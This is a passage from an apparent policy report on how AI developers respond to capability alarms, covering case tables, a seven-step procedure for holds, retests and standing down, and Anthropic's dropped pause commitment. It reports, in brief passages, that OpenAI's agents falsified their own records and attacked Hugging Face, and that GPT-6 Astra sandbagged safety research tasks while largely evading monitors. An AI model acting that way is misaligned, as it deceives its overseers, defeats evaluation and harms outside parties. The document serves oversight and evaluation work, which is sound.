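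Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and Anthropic and METR already have some of the records they would need to tell the explanations apart, including hiring figures and the dates when each internal model became widely available.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Help from AI | Progress speeds up after staff get a better internal model, mostly in teams that use it heavily |
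| More computing for experiments | Progress follows new computing capacity, even in teams that use little AI |
| More or better researchers | Progress follows hiring, after a delay while new staff settle in |
| A single breakthrough | One jump, then a return to the old rate |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Large gains on familiar tests and smaller ones on new or open-ended work |

Records alone may not be enough to identify the cause, because a growing company gets new models, staff and computing power at about the same time. An experiment would be more convincing. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to its newest internal model and others to a year-old one, and give half of each group extra computing power. The results would replace the calculated values in the four cells of the earlier table with measurements. Anthropic would need to judge the results by how much each discovery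 improves a trained model, since counting experiments would reward teams for trying more bad ideas.

Such an experiment would understate AI's contribution, because teams share ideas and those with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the newer one. A short trial could also easily miss the few large discoveries that may account for most progress. The experiment would still be better evidence than an emoji poll, and slowing down a few projects for a month would disrupt the company much less than pausing its research.

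For the November determination, the most useful record is the forecast. Anthropic could give METR a dated copy with the expected benchmark scores, staffing and computing for the next few models, and METR could later publish how far off each forecast was. If progress doubled while staffing and computing grew as planned, Anthropic could not easily attribute the doubling to unexpected hiring or purchases. If progress fell short but everything else went to plan, Anthropic would have a reason for withdrawing the alarm, and others could check that reason.

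## Rules for pausing, checking and standing down

Since 2025, some developers have responded to capability alarms by holding a model back, some have added safeguards and carried on, and some have done neither. The table shows what raised each alarm, which error might explain it, and what the developer did in the meantime.

| Case | What raised the alarm | Suspected error | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
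| Deep research | High hacking scores, though below OpenAI's cutoff | Copied answers | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Time-horizon estimates from 11 to over 270 hours | Cheating, too few long tasks | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking tests and expert opinion | Contamination | Partial hold on internal work, delayed release |
| Gemini, hacking | Capture-the-flag scores | Tests too easy to show the Critical level | Extra safeguards |
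| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN | Experts' judgment | None named | Extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out the capability | Written tests may overstate practical help | ASL-3 safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | All three of OpenAI's hacking thresholds met | Test networks easier than real ones | Most of the High safeguards |
| Anthropic's research pace | Progress two to four times as fast | Human research as the cause, not AI | None |

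By early December 2026, the alarms had ended as follows.

| Case | Evidence that settled it | Who decided | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Offline runs and transcripts | OpenAI | Settled before release | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Other benchmarks and the long-term trend | OpenAI, with METR's opinion | Not published | Below Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | New flaws and attacks on real products | OpenAI | 25 days | Critical |
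| Gemini, hacking | No complete attack in 13 harder challenges | Google | Rechecked with each major model | Below Critical, alert still on |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN | Unpublished analysis | Google | About three months | Below Critical |
| Claude Opus 4 | None so far | Anthropic | Open after 18 months | Safeguards kept |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None so far | OpenAI | Open after ten months | Treated as High |
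| Anthropic's research pace | Staff interviews in April, forecasts in November | Anthropic | Seven months between decisions | Dismissed, then threshold met |

### Where the cases agree and differ

The developer made the final decision every time. Outsiders sometimes reached different conclusions. For example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July, four months before the company declared that they had.

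OpenAI resolved the Astra alarm in under four weeks, largely because it suspected a specific error and could build a test for it. The alarms for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex remain unresolved because neither company had a test that could settle them.

Whether a developer paused depended mostly on whether it had safeguards ready. Deep Think, Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale with their alarms unresolved because most of the safeguards already existed. Astra needed stronger safeguards, so OpenAI held it back.

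Developers also published more when they confirmed an alarm than when they dismissed one. OpenAI described several of the tests behind Astra's Critical rating, while Google did not describe the analysis that cleared Deep Think. Developers should publish more when they dismiss an alarm, because a company waiting to release a model has more reason to be lenient in clearing it.

None of these developers removed safeguards after clearing an alarm, so there is no experience of a complete stand-down to learn from.

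### Published proposals and current practice

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each capability threshold with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, the test might require the model to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

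A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because controlled tests differ from real-world conditions. But no practical test could then show that the capability is missing, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act accordingly.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use them to design cheaper tests. A cheaper test is useful if any model that can pass the limit eval would also pass it. Failing the cheaper test is then evidence that a model lacks the capability, though passing it proves little. Relying on failures also limits the damage from contamination, which can cause a false pass but is unlikely to cause a failure.

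A quick screening test can rule out a dangerous capability only if passing it is necessary for that capability. Success on Google's 13 whole-attack challenges is a prerequisite for autonomous hacking but not for uplift, because a model that can't complete a cyberattack alone might still greatly help a human attacker.

Karnofsky would also have developers commit to delay only for risks whose safeguards are costly or need long preparation. If a quick, cheap measure would deal with a risk, developers should adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. Anthropic's classifiers are arguably now cheap enough for this rule to apply.

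Limit evals and four other proposals are in use to differing degrees.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest practical tests | Optional, as part of "deep dives" | Whole-attack challenges for hacking | Helped fund a laboratory trial |
| Scores fixed before testing | Yes | Yes, for alerts | Dropped in October 2024 |
| Safety margin | Conservative estimates if a model may be sandbagging | Alerts set below the Critical level | Fixed margin dropped in October 2024 |
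| Explicit pause condition | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | A pause is one possible response | Two situations that depend on competitors |
| Independent review | Not required for a determination | Outside experts if needed | Required in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic dropped two of these for practical reasons. It explains in its policy's changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Its original policy also called for a sixfold margin of scale between current models and a threshold, but the company found that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It also acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin.

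These are fair objections to fixing tests years ahead, but they don't apply to a retest after an alarm, because the developer can choose the questions and the passing score a day before running it.

### A seven-step procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these proposals and the lessons of the cases. No developer has adopted it as a whole.

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Apply a hold in proportion to the danger.
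3. Name the suspected error and the test that would expose it.
4. Set a deadline, after which safeguards apply by default.
5. Have someone without a stake in the release check the result.
6. Require positive evidence before standing down.
7. Record and publish dismissals.

### Preserving the evidence and choosing a hold

The developer should save the exact model version that triggered the alarm, along with the questions, grading code, transcripts, tool logs and every score so far. Models change during training, so retesting a later version can't show what was wrong with the original result. Neither the release team nor the model should be able to alter the saved copies, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records during the Hugging Face attack.

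The hold should cover the activities through which the suspected capability could do harm.

| Suspected danger | Hold first | Can usually continue |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Public release, especially of the weights | Internal work and safety testing |
| The model acts without authorisation | Use as an agent with access to real systems | Work in isolated environments |
| The model speeds up AI research | Use in building the next model | Existing products and safety research |

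Anthropic is trying something similar to the last row without waiting for an alarm. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The obvious objection to pausing is that many alarms will turn out to be false, so work will be disrupted unnecessarily. OpenAI limited the disruption with Astra by letting work continue wherever it met the new security controls. A developer with safeguards ready in advance may not need to delay the release at all.

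If the alarm came from something the model did, such as breaking out of a test environment, the hold should last until the developer shows that it can contain the model.

### Naming the error and fixing the test

Before any retest, the developer should name the error it suspects and write down what results it expects if that error caused the alarm and what it expects if the capability is real. For example, if contamination caused a high score, the model should do much worse on new questions of equal difficulty, whereas a real skill should carry over to them.

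A developer could still arrange a retest that no model would pass, for example by using questions that are far too hard or test software that is broken. To guard against this, the developer should first show that a human expert can pass the retest, or that an older model with the relevant skill can pass easier versions of the tasks. Google did not publish such a check for its whole-attack challenges.

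The developer should also decide beforehand how many retests it will run, and report every result.

### A deadline that favours safeguards

About 30 days is a reasonable deadline for most alarms. OpenAI needed 25 days for Astra, and Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. Some questions, such as those that need a laboratory trial, will take much longer.

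If the deadline passes without an answer, the developer should make a precautionary designation and apply every safeguard that the threshold requires. It can then end the hold, provided the safeguards work. If they don't exist yet, the hold has to continue.

This default is meant to counter commercial pressure. If a model were cleared automatically when time ran out, a company could gain by testing slowly. With safeguards as the default, the company has a reason to pay for a good test quickly, because it can drop safeguards it considers unnecessary only after a good test.

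The precaution also needs a review date, perhaps six months later or at the next major release, so that it doesn't become permanent by default, as it did for Opus 4.

### Who checks the result

The person who clears the model should not have a bonus, promotion or product launch that depends on the decision. An internal team can do much of the work if it doesn't report to the people in charge of the release, but its members probably still own shares in the company.

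Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone who works there. Anthropic also warns against choosing reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice.

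The weakness of the rules is that they usually don't require a full outside review when Anthropic dismisses an alarm. Anthropic must get one only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Dismissing an alarm means that the company doesn't consider the model over the threshold. The trust can request a review at other times.

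The shortage of evaluators is a serious objection to reviewing every alarm. Money is less of a problem than it was: METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But its assessment of Anthropic's research pace took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks. Developers could save outside evaluators' time by asking them to check only the alarms they dismiss. A company that confirms an alarm is mostly acting against its own short-term interest, so its finding needs less scrutiny.

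Secrecy mainly limits what can be published, since a reviewer can examine confidential material and publish only a conclusion. In a pilot review of an earlier risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Under Anthropic's current rules, reviewers also judge whether the company's redactions are justified and whether any of them affect the reviewers' disagreements with the report.

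Sharing secrets carries some risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working inside the developer's systems. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. If reviewers already have such access when an alarm is raised, the developer also loses less time negotiating it.

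### Evidence for standing down

Standing down requires both finding a fault in the original test and showing that the model fails a sound one, even with the best available tools and in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

The model may deliberately fail the retest. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

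These were research tasks, so they don't show that Astra hides its abilities in threshold tests. But they suggest it would be useful to present the same problems both as a safety test and as ordinary work. A large gap between the scores would be a reason to keep the hold.

If evaluators suspect contamination, they can also mix the old questions with the new ones. A model that memorised the old answers should still do well on the old questions but badly on the new ones. If the saved version now does badly on both, it may be holding back, or the test set-up may have changed. This check won't detect a model that can tell which questions are new and fails only those.

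Ending the pause and removing the safeguards should be separate decisions. One good negative result may be enough to resume work, but the safeguards should stay in place until a different kind of test also comes back negative.

### Keeping a record of dismissals

A dismissal record should give the date of the alarm, the result that raised it, the suspected error, the test for that error, all the results, and the names of those who decided. It should include any disagreement among staff and state what would reopen the case. A page or two would usually be enough.

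Recording the reasons for dismissing alarms is mainly useful later, when people can compare the dismissals with what happened next. If a developer dismissed twenty alarms in a year and four of the models later proved capable, its standard for dismissal is too low. Without records, the company might remember only the false alarms. In June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff allowed an evaluation to continue despite suspicious activity by its agents. A written reason would have made it easier for someone else to challenge that decision in time.

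In its Risk Reports, Anthropic already has to revisit certain past decisions to use models internally and consider whether they still look reasonable. It also has to give unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, some of whom may notice a weak argument. But its policy doesn't require a list of dismissed alarms.

The public version can omit details that would help attackers or competitors, but it should name the type of error and the type of test. Google could have disclosed both for Deep Think without revealing how to make a weapon. The outside checker should confirm that nothing in the full version contradicts the public one.

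### One alarm with two endings

Suppose a new model solves 78 of 100 problems about failed laboratory procedures. The developer's alert threshold is 60%, and the previous model scored 41%. Someone then discovers that a scientist who wrote many of the problems later used them, with answers, in an online course.

The developer suspects contamination and asks other scientists for 100 new problems. To check that these are as hard as the old ones, it gives both sets to human experts, who score 68% on the old problems and 67% on the new ones. The previous model scores 41% and 40%. The two sets therefore seem about equally hard, and people with the skill can score above the alert threshold.

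Before the retest, the developer commits to a rule based on the 95% margin of error around the retest score. If the whole range is below 60%, the developer will treat the original score as an artefact. If the whole range is above 60%, the alarm stands. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Day | If the score was an artefact | If the skill is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence saved, public release on hold, biological filters on | The same |
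| 3 | Contamination named, rule for the retest fixed | The same |
| 14 | 42% on new problems, 77% on old ones | 71% on new problems, 77% on old ones |
| 18 | Outside checker raises the new score only to 46% | Outside checker finds no fault in the retest |
| 20 | Release hold ends, filters stay on | Precautionary designation, harder tests begin |
| 34 | Expert trial also finds little help, filters come off, dismissal published | Release with filters, after testers fail to get around them |

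In the artefact case, the score of 42% has a range of about 32% to 52%, and even the checker's best attempt, 46%, has an upper limit of 56%. The high score on the old problems suggests that the model was still trying. In the other case, the score of 71% has a range of about 62% to 80%, so contamination can't explain the alarm. That score still doesn't prove that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon, so the developer makes a precautionary designation instead of a determination.

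The developer can't tell the two versions apart until day 14, so until then it does the same things in both, and the hold has to be acceptable in either case. Here the artefact delays the release by less than three weeks, and most internal work continues.

A score of 55%, with a range of about 45% to 65%, would have been inconclusive, and the safeguards would have applied once the deadline passed. A smaller retest would be inconclusive more often. If the model had solved 8 of only 20 new problems, its score would have been 40%, but the upper limit would have been about 61%, too high to clear the model. A small set of new questions can confirm a large skill, as it did for Astra, but is much less useful for ruling one out.

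### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A developer that follows this procedure may still be unable to build adequate safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would stop in that case. It described version 2.2 of its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The promise always had conditions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause in earlier versions of the policy. The original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act.

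Version 3.0 removed the promise and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

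Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the change. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become less receptive to regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined these safeguards to make them easy to achieve, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

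Williams and Freund also report that if crossing a threshold can force a company to stop, the company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed one. Staff may then search harder for faults in an alarming test than in a reassuring one.

Anthropic's later conduct fits this argument. Nine months after dropping the promise, it declared its research threshold met, although its measurements of current models had not yet established a doubling. This is only one case, and the company's stock market listing gave it other reasons to disclose the risk. But it would probably have hesitated longer if the declaration had required a pause.

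The change drew heavy criticism. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. Williams and Freund found that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

Their own first reaction was negative. They argue that the promise made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to the company's reputation, and that a real pause would have credibly signaled danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it.

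They became more positive on closer study, mainly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they think the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic kept some constraints. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It can still pause whenever it sees fit.

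Binding pauses give staff a reason to hide alarms, but Anthropic didn't need to give up all of them to address that. It could have promised a short hold after each serious alarm, with safeguards applied by default when the hold ended. A 30-day hold gives staff much less reason to hide an alarm than an indefinite one does. The promise would also have given outsiders something specific to check.

### Pausing while competitors continue

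Anthropic has continued to delay models voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Lotz reports that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

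Johnson describes two other delays from the same essay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and it restricted one model's internal use while it strengthened monitoring. It announced both delays less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so a company can delay a model despite commercial pressure. But the delays were voluntary, so Anthropic could end them at any time.

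A delay by one company does little to slow AI as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait before using new models for research would do more if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are uncertain, but the difference makes sense because Anthropic's research continues during the training delay, while the 14-day wait restricts it.

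The main purpose of a hold after an alarm is to give the developer time to put protections in place, not to slow the industry. OpenAI used its weeks with Astra to encrypt the weights, extend its monitoring and test its safeguards. Those protections reduced the danger from Astra no matter what other companies did.

How much harm one developer can prevent by pausing alone also depends on the threat. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one, and a pause prevents little misuse. But a pause can still prevent accidents involving the developer's own model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, stricter limits on those agents could have prevented the attack even if every other company had changed nothing. A developer should therefore be slower to abandon a hold on internal use than a hold on release, even in a close race.

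A pause might also influence competitors. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which gives his account some support. The same influence could also spread weaker commitments.

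Companies are more likely to stop if their competitors have to stop too. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects judgments about risk to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A government would face the same contaminated tests and wide margins of error as a company, so it would need its own rules for checking an alarm and standing down.

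Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit doesn't depend on a capability test, so a leaked answer key can't trigger it and a developer can't escape it by finding a fault in a benchmark. But it would slow harmless research along with dangerous research, even when there is no alarm.
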